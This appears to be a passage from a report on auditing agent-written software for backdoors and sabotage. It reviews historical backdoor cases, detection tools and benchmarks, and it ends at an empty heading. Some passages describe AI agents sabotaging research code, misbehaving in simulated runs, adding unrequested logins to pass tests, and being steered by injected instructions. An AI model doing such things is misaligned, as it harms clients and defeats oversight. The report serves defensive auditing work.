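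Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that the XZ, PHP, vsFTPd and ProFTPD incidents went undetected for days and came to light only through manual inspection and chance. The XZ backdoor went undetected for longer than that, but its discovery did depend on chance, because one person happened to know how long a login should take and investigated a half-second delay.

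Chance played a smaller part in finding the PHP backdoor. Attackers broke into the project's Git server and added malicious commits, but developers who routinely read new commits found the first one within hours, according to the PHP developer Nikita Popov. The code never reached an official release. This is the best result in the table, and it came from ordinary code review, which some teams using agents have stopped doing.

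Attackers replaced the vsFTPd and ProFTPD packages on the download servers, so an audit of the projects' own source code would not have found the backdoors. The altered vsFTPd package did not match its author's digital signature, so anyone who checked the signature before installing it would have had reason to stop.

Juniper's is the only one of the five backdoors found by reviewing existing code. Worrall (2015) said in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" that could let an attacker take control of a firewall and decrypt private connections. SiliconANGLE (2015) reported that the code had been there for at least three years. The earliest affected versions date from 2012 or before, according to a news story based on Juniper's release notes and reposted by Information Security News. The part that gave control of the firewall may be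 newer, because Juniper later narrowed the list of versions that contained it.

The case shows that a code review can find a backdoor, but not how often reviews do. Worrall did not explain what prompted the review or how much code it covered. Any checks Juniper ran on earlier releases had missed the backdoor for years.

The search went much faster after Juniper announced the backdoor. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015), an employee of the security firm Fox-IT said that they had identified the backdoor's password in six hours. Outsiders by then knew that a backdoor existed and which versions contained it, and they could compare those versions with the repaired ones. An auditor who knows only that a codebase might contain a backdoor has none of this information. This speed is also a reason to have the repair ready before announcing a backdoor, as Juniper did. Rapid7 found about 26,000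 of the firewalls accepting remote logins from the internet.

Suspicion of a person can narrow a search in the same way. Freund thought the XZ committer was probably involved, rather than the victim of a break-in, because the activity had lasted several weeks and the committer had discussed related changes on mailing lists. Within hours, Delalande (2024) replied to Freund in *Re*, asking for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel patches involving the same person.

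### The TrueCrypt audit

TrueCrypt was a free disk-encryption program written by anonymous developers. In 2013, after leaks about American surveillance, many users wondered whether it contained a backdoor. The cryptographer Matthew Green and the security researcher Kenneth White raised roughly $70,000 from the public for an audit. Separately, a researcher in Montreal rebuilt the Windows version from source and could explain every difference from the official download, so the auditors had good reason to think the source they were reading matched the program people used.

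In the first phase of the audit, the security firm iSEC Partners examined the Windows driver and the bootloader, which asks for the password before the computer starts. Its 2014 report listed 11 problems, four of medium severity and the rest lower. In the second phase, a team from NCC Group examined the encryption and reported four problems in 2015, two of them of high severity. Neither team found evidence of a backdoor.

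One of the two serious problems was in how TrueCrypt generated the random numbers it used to create keys. It requested some of them from Windows, and if that request failed, which was very unlikely, it continued with its other sources and gave no warning. Either a saboteur or a careless programmer could have left out the check. iSEC had already found that the code it read fell short of the expected standard, with too few comments and some outdated functions. A missing check in code like that is weak evidence of sabotage, because haste could easily explain it. iSEC judged that the vulnerabilities it found were accidental.

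In September 2015, James Forshaw of Google found two more vulnerabilities in the Windows driver, which iSEC had already reviewed. The more serious one let a person with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The audit was competent and worth doing, but specialists paid to read the code had missed a serious fault that nobody had tried to hide. Their failure to find a backdoor should therefore have reduced users' suspicion but not ended it.

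### Re-reading 435 Linux commits

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used two false identities to send faulty patches to the Linux kernel's maintainers, to test whether reviewers would notice. Of the five patches they sent, one was an ordinary repair sent from the wrong account, and another was meant to be faulty but turned out to be correct. The other three contained real faults, and the maintainers accepted none of them.

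The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated the affair and concluded in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) that the review process had worked as intended. That conclusion is slightly generous. According to the Linux news site LWN, quoted at length in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, maintainers sometimes rejected the patches for reasons other than the planted bug, so the three rejections don't mean that reviewers recognised three planted faults.

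The search began in April 2021, when another developer at the university sent poor patches from an experimental static-analysis tool. Maintainers suspected that the experiment had resumed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked the community to stop accepting the university's work and proposed undoing 190 of its earlier changes. Developers then re-read everything they could trace to the researchers and published the result 15 days later.

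| Result of the re-review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| In need of removal or repair | 39 |
| Faulty, but already repaired | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Faulty, removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

The 39 include the accidentally correct patch, which the developers removed because it was submitted under a false name. Excluding that patch, 64 of the 435 commits, or about 15%, were faulty when maintainers accepted them. Nobody re-read a similar set of commits by other people, so we cannot tell whether 15% is high for Linux. The search found dozens of faults that the first review had missed, but none that anyone had planted.

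The re-reading was feasible only because suspicion had fallen on a few people. Linux had passed one million commits in 2020, so the developers re-read fewer than one in 2,000. The board's report thanks 85 of them, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). At the same pace, the same people would have needed more than 90 years to re-read all one million. This estimate is crude, since most of them also had other work, but it gives some idea of how much a list of suspects helps.

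Searching for the university's email addresses was not enough to draw up the list, because some of the researchers had used private ones. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed the findings but added an address missing from the final list, that of a visiting student who had sent four more patches.

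Removing all the patches would have been a mistake. Almost all of them addressed some real problem, according to LWN, so undoing them would have brought back old bugs. After about a week of review, LWN counted 42 still due for removal. Deleting everything written by an agent that an auditor distrusts would probably cause the same problem, because the agent's bug fixes would be deleted too.

The maintainers misjudged the motive for the April patches, and they had little chance of judging it correctly from the code. One LWN reader thought the patches so poor that nobody could have distinguished them from bad faith. The commenter viro (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, went further and asked for evidence that malicious patches have any recognisable features that innocent mistakes lack. The re-review provides no such evidence, and it was the university's disclosures and emails that eventually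 showed the intent. The board removed flawed patches whatever the intent behind them, which is sensible for an auditor too, since a vulnerability is equally dangerous whether or not it was deliberate.

### Huawei's code and Britain's evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone networks. It belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed British security clearance, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, oversaw the technical work. A board of officials, network operators and Huawei executives reported on it each year.

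According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The report describes badly managed code. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

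Huawei used commercial static analysis tools extensively, but the quality of its code hardly improved. Its developers had also suppressed warnings they should have dealt with. In places, the code appeared to use safe functions but used unsafe ones, which the board said made an auditor's job "exceptionally hard". The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it. Hiding bad practice is not the same as planting a backdoor, but both mislead someone reading the code.

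In 2018, the centre also could not confirm that the source code it examined was the source of the programs running in British networks, because Huawei's build process was so disorderly. By the time of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, about nine years after the centre opened, it had confirmed this for eight builds. Each match was still a special project rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process (the earlier section on provenance explains reproducible builds).

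The centre also struggled to keep up. It aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least every two years, but in 2019 four British operators were using five different versions of one 5G base station, and each version needed its own analysis. In another product, Huawei's fix for critical vulnerabilities introduced a new major issue. The number of reported faults rose significantly that year. The NCSC attributed the rise to the centre's growing skill and some especially poor components, not to worse code overall, and a rising count in any audit can have the same causes.

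By the end of 2020, Huawei had made sustained progress on individual faults, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement in quality. A decade of expert examination had given British operators a good knowledge of the defects, but the software was still not well made.

The board's 2019 report said that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had identified were the result of Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) made a much broader claim, announcing that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology. The NCSC's judgement covers only the faults the centre found, not faults it missed or programs it couldn't match to their source. Whether there was a backdoor may also matter less than the argument over Huawei suggested, because an attacker who knew about the many serious vulnerabilities and could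 reach the equipment would not have needed one.

### The backdoors nobody has found

Somebody found all five backdoors in the table, but nobody knows how many others have gone undetected. As one LWN reader pointed out in the discussion of Minnesota, an attacker who sent faulty patches without publishing a paper about them would probably never be caught.

The missing cases also distort the times in the table. Suppose attackers plant ten backdoors this year. Five come to light within a month, and the other five would take 20 years. Someone who looks at the record two years from now will see only the first five and may conclude that backdoors rarely last. Juniper's three years give reason to doubt that, and although this is the longest time among the five cases in the table, undiscovered backdoors may last longer.

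The ways people found the known backdoors are also a biased sample. Slow logins exposed the XZ backdoor, which shows that symptoms can lead to a discovery, but not what share of backdoors cause symptoms. Popular open-source software also has far more people watching it than a company's internal system does. Searches that found nothing can't correct for this bias. The TrueCrypt auditors, for example, would have written much the same report whether the program was clean or they had missed something. Experiments with planted faults, which the next section covers, avoid this problem.

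### How far the lessons carry over to agents

Some of these lessons apply whether people or agents wrote the code. Attackers can break into a Git server or replace a download in either case, and signatures and rebuilt programs are equally useful against them. A company whose agents wrote all its code should still consider, when it finds a backdoor, that an outside attacker may have planted it.

Suspicion of an author is much less useful if one model wrote the whole codebase. The Linux developers could exclude more than 99.9% of their history from their search, but a company that distrusts its only coding agent has to search all of its code. To narrow the search, it needs to suspect something more specific, such as a particular session, a bad instruction file or a period when someone else had access, and that requires records it may not have kept.

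Intent is also harder to establish when an AI agent wrote the code. Freund could draw on several weeks of a person's conduct, and the Linux board could write to a university and get a reply. An auditor can partly replace the record of conduct with a session log, but has no author left to contact.

The faulty patches of April 2021 may be the closest parallel to agent-written code, because a program had produced them and nobody had checked them properly. Experienced maintainers mistook them for an attack. An auditor of a codebase full of similar mistakes could do the same, or could dismiss a planted fault as another careless mistake. Cleaner code should make both errors less likely. If agents on a well-run project make as few memory errors as those in the Wisconsin experiment did, odd code will stand out more than it would have at Huawei.

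New software also lacks the history that helped Freund, who knew how fast logins had been before the update. If a program has always been slow, its users will probably assume that this is normal. An auditor can still investigate unexplained delays and memory errors, but has no earlier version to show when they began.

Auditors of AI-written code may have one advantage over people who searched for earlier backdoors. A human attacker usually works on one or a few projects, but the same model writes code for thousands of companies. If the model tended to insert a particular kind of fault, the fault would probably turn up in many codebases. Once one company found it, the others could learn what to look for, but only if that company published its findings. This would not help against a fault that an agent introduced in one place because of something specific to that task.

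## Experiments on detecting planted backdoors and sabotage

In these experiments, researchers plant harmful code themselves or use programs with a known backdoor, then check how much a method detects. This avoids the bias in the historical record, because the researchers know what there is to find. In published results, methods detect anywhere from nearly all of the harmful code to less than half, depending heavily on the kind of harm. None of the experiments used a large codebase written by agents, so auditors have to extrapolate from other software.

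### Projects that are malicious throughout

Some projects exist only to do harm. An apparently useful free tool may steal the passwords of everyone who runs it, for example, and an auditor could find one among the packages that an agent installed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALTOTAL*, describe a cheap way to find such projects:

1. MalTotal finds every place where a project performs an operation that malicious programs rely on, such as running a system command or sending data over a network.
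2. It works backwards from each place and collects the code that leads there.
3. An AI model reads this extract and judges what the code is for.

In a trial on 2,168 GitHub projects, MalTotal's model cost $5.19 to run, compared with $86.25 for having it read every file. On test collections in five programming languages, MalTotal found between 87.5% and 96.9% of the malicious projects, and at least 93% of the projects it flagged were malicious.

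Zhao and colleagues then scanned 120,000 projects that another research group had singled out for suspicious signs of popularity, such as fake endorsements. The scan cost about $338, and security researchers reviewed everything it flagged.

| Result of the review | Projects |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 564 |
| Openly described as security research, security testing or a malware collection | 487 |
| False alarm | 502 |
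| Total flagged | 1,553 |

About a third of MalTotal's reports in the large scan were false alarms, a much larger share than on the test collections. The share rose because malicious projects were rarer in the scan, not because MalTotal had become less accurate. For at least three of the five languages, half of the test projects were malicious, while reviewers confirmed fewer than one in 200 of the scanned projects as malicious. The false positive rate was only about 0.4%, but across 120,000 projects that still meant roughly 500 false alarms. Nobody reviewed the projects that MalTotal did not flag, so its recall in the large scan is unknown.

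Detection also depends heavily on the choice of model. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) compared 13 models on 370 malicious packages and 3,700 safe ones. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones, and their average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. If a model with a score of 0.40 caught every malicious package, three quarters of the packages it flagged would be safe. A model near the top of that range would be well suited to checking the packages in an agent-written codebase.

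These results provide little evidence about detecting a backdoor in an otherwise legitimate program. MalTotal's reviewers counted a project as malicious only if its intent was undeniable, which is easier to establish when the whole project serves a harmful purpose than when only a few lines do.

### Backdoors in new changes

Lily, the tool that Kokkonis and colleagues present in *Not In My Git Yard*, checks each change to an honest program for a new backdoor. It fuzzes the program for ten minutes and records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Lily reports an input only if it meets two conditions:

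- The combination of system calls it causes never occurs when the new version runs on a collection of ordinary inputs.
- The previous version does not behave that way on the same input.

Suppose an update to the online shop's server adds a secret password that starts a program that accepts commands, instead of producing the error message that any other wrong password would. If the fuzzer finds the password, Lily detects that the behaviour is both unusual and new, then picks out the changed lines involved. For the backdoored vsFTPd release, this reduced 1,407 lines of differences to seven, which a person can read in a minute or two.

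Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on changes to 13 programs and repeated every test 20 times, because fuzzing is partly random.

| | Backdoored versions | Runs that found the backdoor | Safe versions | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commits | 13 | 233 of 260 (90%) | 432 | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Whole releases | 50 | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 50 | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Every backdoored version set off an alarm in at least one of its 20 runs, so repeating the check helps. The lowest detection rate for a single commit was 13 of 20 runs, or 65%. At that rate, three runs would find the backdoor about 96% of the time, but they would also produce up to three times as many false alarms.

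The 63 backdoored versions contain only 13 different backdoors, three of them from the real attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, so the experiment is smaller than the number of runs suggests. Most of the false alarms on commits came from very large merges, which may be more common when agents write the code. Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.2% is low enough for everyday use. At that rate, Lily would have raised about six false alarms over the 2,822 pull requests at A Place for Mom.

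Lily is much less useful for a retrospective audit because it works by comparing the code with an earlier version. If that version already contains the backdoor, both versions behave the same way and Lily reports nothing. Kokkonis and colleagues say that it detects only backdoors added after a project starts using it, and they recommend auditing the existing code once with their older tool, Rosa, then using Lily to check later changes. A company whose agents wrote everything from the first commit may have no version that anyone has examined, so it would have to start with Rosa.

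### Backdoors already in the code

Rosa compares inputs with each other instead of comparing two versions. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, start from the idea that similar inputs should have similar effects. Two wrong passwords, for instance, should both lead to an error message. The search has four steps:

1. For one minute, a fuzzer collects a varied set of inputs as examples of how the program normally behaves.
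2. The fuzzer then runs for several hours. For each new input, Rosa looks for the example that it most resembles.
3. Rosa compares the system calls that the two inputs cause and reports a difference.
4. A person checks the report, which takes about two minutes.

The test set contained 17 backdoors. Seven were real, from the firmware of four network devices and from PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and the other ten were artificial. A researcher who had not worked on Rosa planted most of the artificial ones, and Rosa's developers searched for those without knowing how they worked.

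The tool Rosa found each of the 17 backdoors in at least some of its eight-hour runs. It succeeded in 156 of 180 runs (87%), after about an hour and a half on average, and left about seven reports for a person to check. Stringer, an older tool, took seconds or minutes but found only four of the backdoors and left an average of 308 items to check.

Rosa's 17 successes include a backdoor in a Belkin router that it never found with standard starting inputs. It found the backdoor in seven of ten further runs, after the researchers chose starting inputs aimed at the relevant part of the program. The researchers already knew about the backdoor, but an auditor would have to choose such inputs for every exposed part of the software.

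In the 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor. Whenever it did produce one, Rosa recognised it. Auditors who want better results should therefore improve the starting inputs and run the fuzzer for longer. The researchers left the XZ backdoor out of the test set because fuzzing could not have triggered it in any reasonable time, so even a long search that finds nothing does not rule out a backdoor.

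Reports alone do not show that a program has a backdoor. The ten unsuccessful Belkin runs produced an average of about four reports each for a person to check, all of them false alarms, and a clean program could easily produce as many.

Rosa is still the best published method for an auditor who suspects a backdoor in existing code, at least for software that resembles the servers, libraries and command-line tools in the experiment. It has been of little use so far for judging ordinary web applications, because none of the 17 cases was one. The cases also didn't include a missing ownership check like the one in the shop's invoice function.

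### Backdoors in compiled programs

Sometimes an auditor has only the compiled program, or cannot confirm that it matches the source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can find backdoors using only the compiled program. They planted backdoors in four open-source network programs, compiled them and removed the names that would have helped a reader. The agents could use free tools that turn machine code back into something resembling source code. In most tasks, an agent had to report both that there was a backdoor and where it was.

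Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks 26 models on BinaryAudit, a benchmark of 33 tasks, some of which use clean programs or test only whether an agent can operate the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 shared the best detection rate, 49%, but Gemini also reported a backdoor in 17% of its runs on clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest reasoning setting may be the better choice, since its detection rate was 46% and it raised no false alarms.

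Gemini's 49% is an average of very different results. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* (2026) lists three runs for each task, and adding them up by program gives these totals:

| Program | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| dnsmasq | Assigns and looks up network addresses | 21 of 24 |
| lighttpd | Serves web pages | 4 of 15 |
| Sozu | Distributes traffic between servers | 3 of 9 |
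| Dropbear | Handles remote logins | 0 of 9 |
| Total | | 28 of 57 (49%) |

The average is far too low for dnsmasq and far too high for Dropbear. The false positive rate is also uncertain. With four false alarms in 24 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. Even zero false alarms in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 10%.

Grabowski and colleagues describe the planted backdoors as relatively obvious to a skilled human analyst. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a system command, but assumed this was normal for the program and never checked where the command came from. Better searching would not have prevented this mistake, because the model had already found the code.

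The record of best scores ends in February 2026, and Quesma has published no results for the much stronger models released later that year. They may well do better, though progress has been uneven. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting found only 18%, well below the older GPT-5.2-Codex. All 99 of Gemini's runs cost $68.43 in total, so an auditor could cheaply run these tests on a current model before trusting it with a client's software.

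### Why most of the alarms would be false

Suppose a company has 10,000 software components and 100 of them contain a backdoor. A detector with Gemini's rates would find 49 of the 100. It would also flag 17% of the 9,900 clean components, which is 1,683. The share of alarms that are true would be

$$\frac{0.49 \times 0.01}{0.49 \times 0.01 + 0.17 \times 0.99} \approx 2.8\%$$

At Xiong and Zhang's pace of 24 minutes per warning, checking the 1,732 alarms would take about 690 hours, or 14 hours for each real backdoor found. It would still miss the other 51 backdoors.

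Lowering the false positive rate would improve precision much more than raising recall would. A detector that found all 100 backdoors but kept the same false positive rate would be right in only 5.6% of its alarms. Grabowski and colleagues say that a practical malware detector should wrongly flag less than 0.001% of clean programs. At that rate, even a detector with 49% recall would be right in more than 99% of its alarms in this example.

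Requiring repeated runs of the analysis to agree can remove some false alarms. An auditor who accepted only the backdoor reports on which all three of Gemini's runs agreed would have flagged none of the eight clean programs, but the share of backdoor tasks solved would have fallen from 49% to 32%. An input that triggers the backdoor is still better evidence than agreement among three runs.

Backdoors are probably much rarer than one in 100 components in ordinary software. If only one component in 10,000 had a backdoor, about one alarm in 3,500 would point to a real one. There is no direct estimate of the rate in agent-written code, but two groups have tested how often agents sabotage their work. Kirk, Souly and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute gave four Claude models opportunities to sabotage safety research and saw no unprompted sabotage (*Evaluating whether AI models would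 sabotage AI safety research*). Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) at Google DeepMind found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs. The rate fell close to zero when the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

The two experiments suggest that an auditor should expect deliberate harm by an agent to be rare, and should ask for strong evidence before treating an alarm as real. However, neither experiment measured how often agents put backdoors in commercial software, and an outside attacker could add one even if the agents behave well.

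### Vulnerabilities that look like mistakes

Someone who wants access to a program can also plant an ordinary-looking vulnerability. Kokkonis and colleagues point out in *ROSA* that whoever plants it can more plausibly claim it was a mistake, but that the usual bug-finding tools can detect it. The auditor does not need a separate method, since a crash caused by a planted memory error looks the same as any other.

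The largest test with planted vulnerabilities was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by the American defence research agency DARPA. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses its final, held in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that worked for about 143 hours without human help. The scored part contained 63 vulnerabilities in open-source projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. The organisers had made most of the vulnerabilities by hand, based on old ones, so that AI models could not recall the answers from training.

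The systems earned points for inputs that made a program fail and for repairs that kept it working. They also had to judge whether 13 warnings from static analysis were valid, five of which were false. Reports that wrongly linked separate findings could lose points. This scoring is closer to an auditor's work than a test that rewards listing many suspected flaws.

The systems were not asked to judge whether a vulnerability was deliberate, and they did not need to know this to find it. The results for AI reviewers on known vulnerabilities, where the best agent found 72%, are therefore a reasonable guide to this kind of harm. They may somewhat overstate how much sabotage reviewers would find, because most of those vulnerabilities were accidental and a saboteur has reason to choose ones that reviewers will miss.

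### Research code that gives misleading results

Sabotage can make a program lead its users to a false conclusion without causing errors or giving anyone access to a computer. This would be serious in software that tests medicines or forecasts a company's sales. Auditing Sabotage Bench, a benchmark from April 2026, measures how well auditors detect such sabotage in research code. It contains nine machine-learning research codebases, each with an unsabotaged version and one or two versions altered to change the main finding.

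In each test, the auditor received a paper and a codebase that had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditor gave a probability of sabotage and a ranked list of five proposed corrections. The benchmark's designers summarised the probabilities with a measure called AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{a sabotaged codebase gets a higher score than an honest one})$$

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one sabotaged and one honest codebase, in which the sabotaged one gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose an auditor gives three sabotaged codebases scores of 80, 60 and 30, and three honest ones 70, 40 and 20. The sabotaged codebase has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect auditor would get 1.

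| | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | People assisted by models |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Right correction ranked first | 42% | 38% |
| Right correction among the five | 53% | 54% |

An AUROC of 0.77 is clearly better than guessing, but the model still ranked the honest codebase as more suspicious in roughly a quarter of the pairs. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, not the share of alarms that were true, so an auditor who is far too suspicious of everything can still do well. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors tended to be too suspicious, because honest research code contains plenty of bugs and odd choices. Claude Opus 4.6 tended not to be suspicious enough, and often gave a probability of sabotage below 50% even when it had proposed the right correction.

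The comparison between people and models is imperfect. The people had two hours per codebase, which some of them considered short. They also started with an audit by GPT-5.2, so their results partly reflect the contents of that audit. With more time and no AI report, they might have done better or worse.

Auditors generally found coding errors far more often than misleading design choices. A coding error contradicts what the program is supposed to do, whereas judging a design choice requires knowledge of the subject. An auditor of forecasting software, for example, should therefore involve someone who understands forecasting, and ideally have that person independently reproduce an important result.

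The designers also had Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage the codebases. The best AUROC on those versions was 0.80, and the best auditor ranked the right correction first in 68% of cases. These results are encouraging for audits of agent-written code, but nine codebases is a small sample, and a current model might do better both as saboteur and as auditor.

### What an auditor can expect to find

The percentages below measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other, but they give an auditor some idea of which searches are likely to be worthwhile.

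| Kind of harm | Best available result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Project that is malicious throughout | 88–97% of test projects found | A third of the alarms in a large scan were false |
| Backdoor in a new commit | Found in 90% of ten-minute runs | Needs an earlier version without the backdoor |
| Backdoor in existing code | Found in 87% of eight-hour runs | The fuzzer has to set it off |
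| Backdoor in a compiled program | Found in 49% of runs | Up to 17% of runs on clean programs gave a false alarm |
| Vulnerability that looks like a mistake | 72% of known vulnerabilities found | Most of them were accidental |
| Misleading research results | Right correction ranked first in 42% of cases | Only nine codebases |

Checking every installed package for openly malicious code is the easiest decision, because it takes little effort and usually works. Fuzzing the most exposed programs with Rosa makes sense if they control access to something valuable. Searching for ordinary vulnerabilities is worthwhile even if no one suspects sabotage, and may also catch some deliberate ones. Software that produces misleading results is the hardest to deal with, since the auditor may have to redo part of the work it was built for.

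### Why code rarely shows intent

Even when a detector finds the right lines, the auditor may not be able to tell whether anyone meant harm. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, complain that people use "backdoor" casually, without a rigorous definition. Most proposed definitions refer to someone's purpose. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices*, counts a hidden mechanism as a backdoor only if it was included intentionally. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes that a mechanism must meet three tests: intent, consent and access.

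An auditor can run the program to investigate access, and can investigate consent by asking the owner whether anyone approved the mechanism. Intent is harder to investigate because the same code can serve different purposes. Grabowski and colleagues note that network routers often contain hidden administrator passwords so that the manufacturer can fix problems remotely. Anyone who discovers such a password gets the same access, whatever the manufacturer intended.

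Experts can also mistake harmless code for a backdoor. When Kokkonis and colleagues assembled the test set for Rosa, they considered a suspected backdoor from earlier research, a set of built-in login details in a TRENDnet device. These turned out to be a harmless workaround for users who had left their own login details blank.

MalTotal's results show how much a project's classification can depend on information outside the code. Its reviewers excluded 487 flagged projects because of their descriptions. Similar code without such a description might have counted as malicious. A description is evidence of a project's purpose, but it can be false.

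When an agent wrote the code, the auditor must also consider whose intent to look for. A developer may have asked for a temporary login and forgotten to remove it, or an attacker may have slipped an instruction into a file the agent read. The agent may also have added the login without being asked, because it made a test easier to pass. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the Gemini models' misdeeds to "overeagerness", meaning the models pursued their goal or played their role too zealously. The finished code could be identical in all three cases.

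Code that collects passwords and sends them to a stranger's server is unlikely to have an innocent explanation, though it doesn't identify the person responsible. For anything less blatant, the auditor needs to check the session log and the agent's instructions, and question the people involved. If none of these explains an undocumented login, the auditor can still report that it exists, what it gives access to and which commit added it.

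## Repairing, isolating or rewriting: lessons from old code

After an audit, the client has a list of faults and must decide what to do with each affected part of the software. The client can patch the part with as few code changes as possible, isolate it so that its faults do less harm, delete it, or have agents rewrite it from a specification. Owners of old software faced similar choices long before agents wrote code.

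### The year 2000 repairs

For decades, programmers saved storage space by recording years as two digits. In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39. A year later, it would calculate 00 − 60 = −60. A single Y2K fault like this was usually easy to correct, but it could be anywhere in millions of lines of poorly documented code, some of it more than 20 years old.

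The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, gave federal agencies a plan for the work. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) has five phases:

1. **Awareness.** Senior managers learn about the problem and put someone in charge.
2. **Assessment.** The agency lists all its systems, notes what work depends on each one and whether the source code still exists, and ranks them by the harm a failure would do and when it would happen.
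3. **Renovation.** The agency converts, replaces or retires each system.
4. **Validation.** It tests the results, separately and together.
5. **Implementation.** It puts the systems back into service, sometimes running the old and new versions side by side.

The inventory took longer than planned. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 largest departments and agencies had finished the assessment phase. *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) reports that many organisations also found that their existing inventories were wrong or missing.

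GAO forecast that validation would take more than a year and over half of the budget. It had good reason to, since agencies had to test how dozens of systems worked together and look for errors that the repairs had introduced. Testing probably takes an even larger share when agents do the repairs. Suppose a clean-up costs $100,000, half for repairs and half for testing. If agents make the repairs 90% cheaper and testing costs the same, the total falls only to $55,000, and testing accounts for 91% of it.

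Some organisations chose a cheaper patch called windowing, which kept the two-digit years and changed how programs read them. With a pivot year of 50, a program reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. This works until the program has to handle dates in 2050 or later. It can fail earlier if programs with different pivots exchange dates. A program with a pivot of 30 reads "40" as 1940, while one with a pivot of 50 reads it as 2040. Testing the programs separately would not reveal the fault, because each applies its own rule correctly.

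### Was the money well spent?

Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K repairs cost. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, put the total at $200 billion worldwide, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). Other estimates collected by the Senate committee reached $500 billion. Some forecasts had been too high and others too low. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* gives a 1996 estimate of $30 billion for the federal government, which eventually spent about $8.5 billion. AT&T's estimate of its own costs rose from $300 million to $900 million, according to the committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

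The new year brought hundreds of reported computer problems, including delayed Medicare payments and double billing by some credit card companies, but no serious disruption. The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, though Slate later pointed out that the committee had avoided looking deeply into the question. Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist who had been sceptical before 2000, argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. He points out that Italy had no serious failures either, even though its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. He thinks most organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed everything else when it failed.

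The committee's explanation was that countries that started late did more work in the last two months than outsiders realised, and learned from those that had started earlier. Many also set their computers' clocks back. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have copied the Italians and saved most of its money. This argument is good for ordinary systems but weaker for critical ones. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin in a later blog post, *Y2K*, had found faults that would have affected laboratories testing samples from millions of patients. Quiggin accepts that repairing critical systems early made sense, but he objects to things like advice to check whether microwave ovens were ready.

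Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the Y2K problem, argued that company boards would never have let managers waste hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). Quiggin's account of the incentives makes this less convincing. Managers who did too little risked blame for any failure, while those who did too much could say their repairs had prevented one. An audit's client has the same reason to overspend, and an auditor who also sells repairs has an even stronger reason to encourage it.

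One way to avoid this is to test a sample before paying to repair a whole class of suspected faults. In early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of the chips built into other devices would fail. Tests late that year suggested the rate was 0.001%.

Fixing faults only when they cause trouble is reasonable for the shop's product pages but a bad policy for vulnerabilities. A wrong date usually shows up on somebody's bill, but an attacker may copy customer data for months without anyone noticing.

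### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

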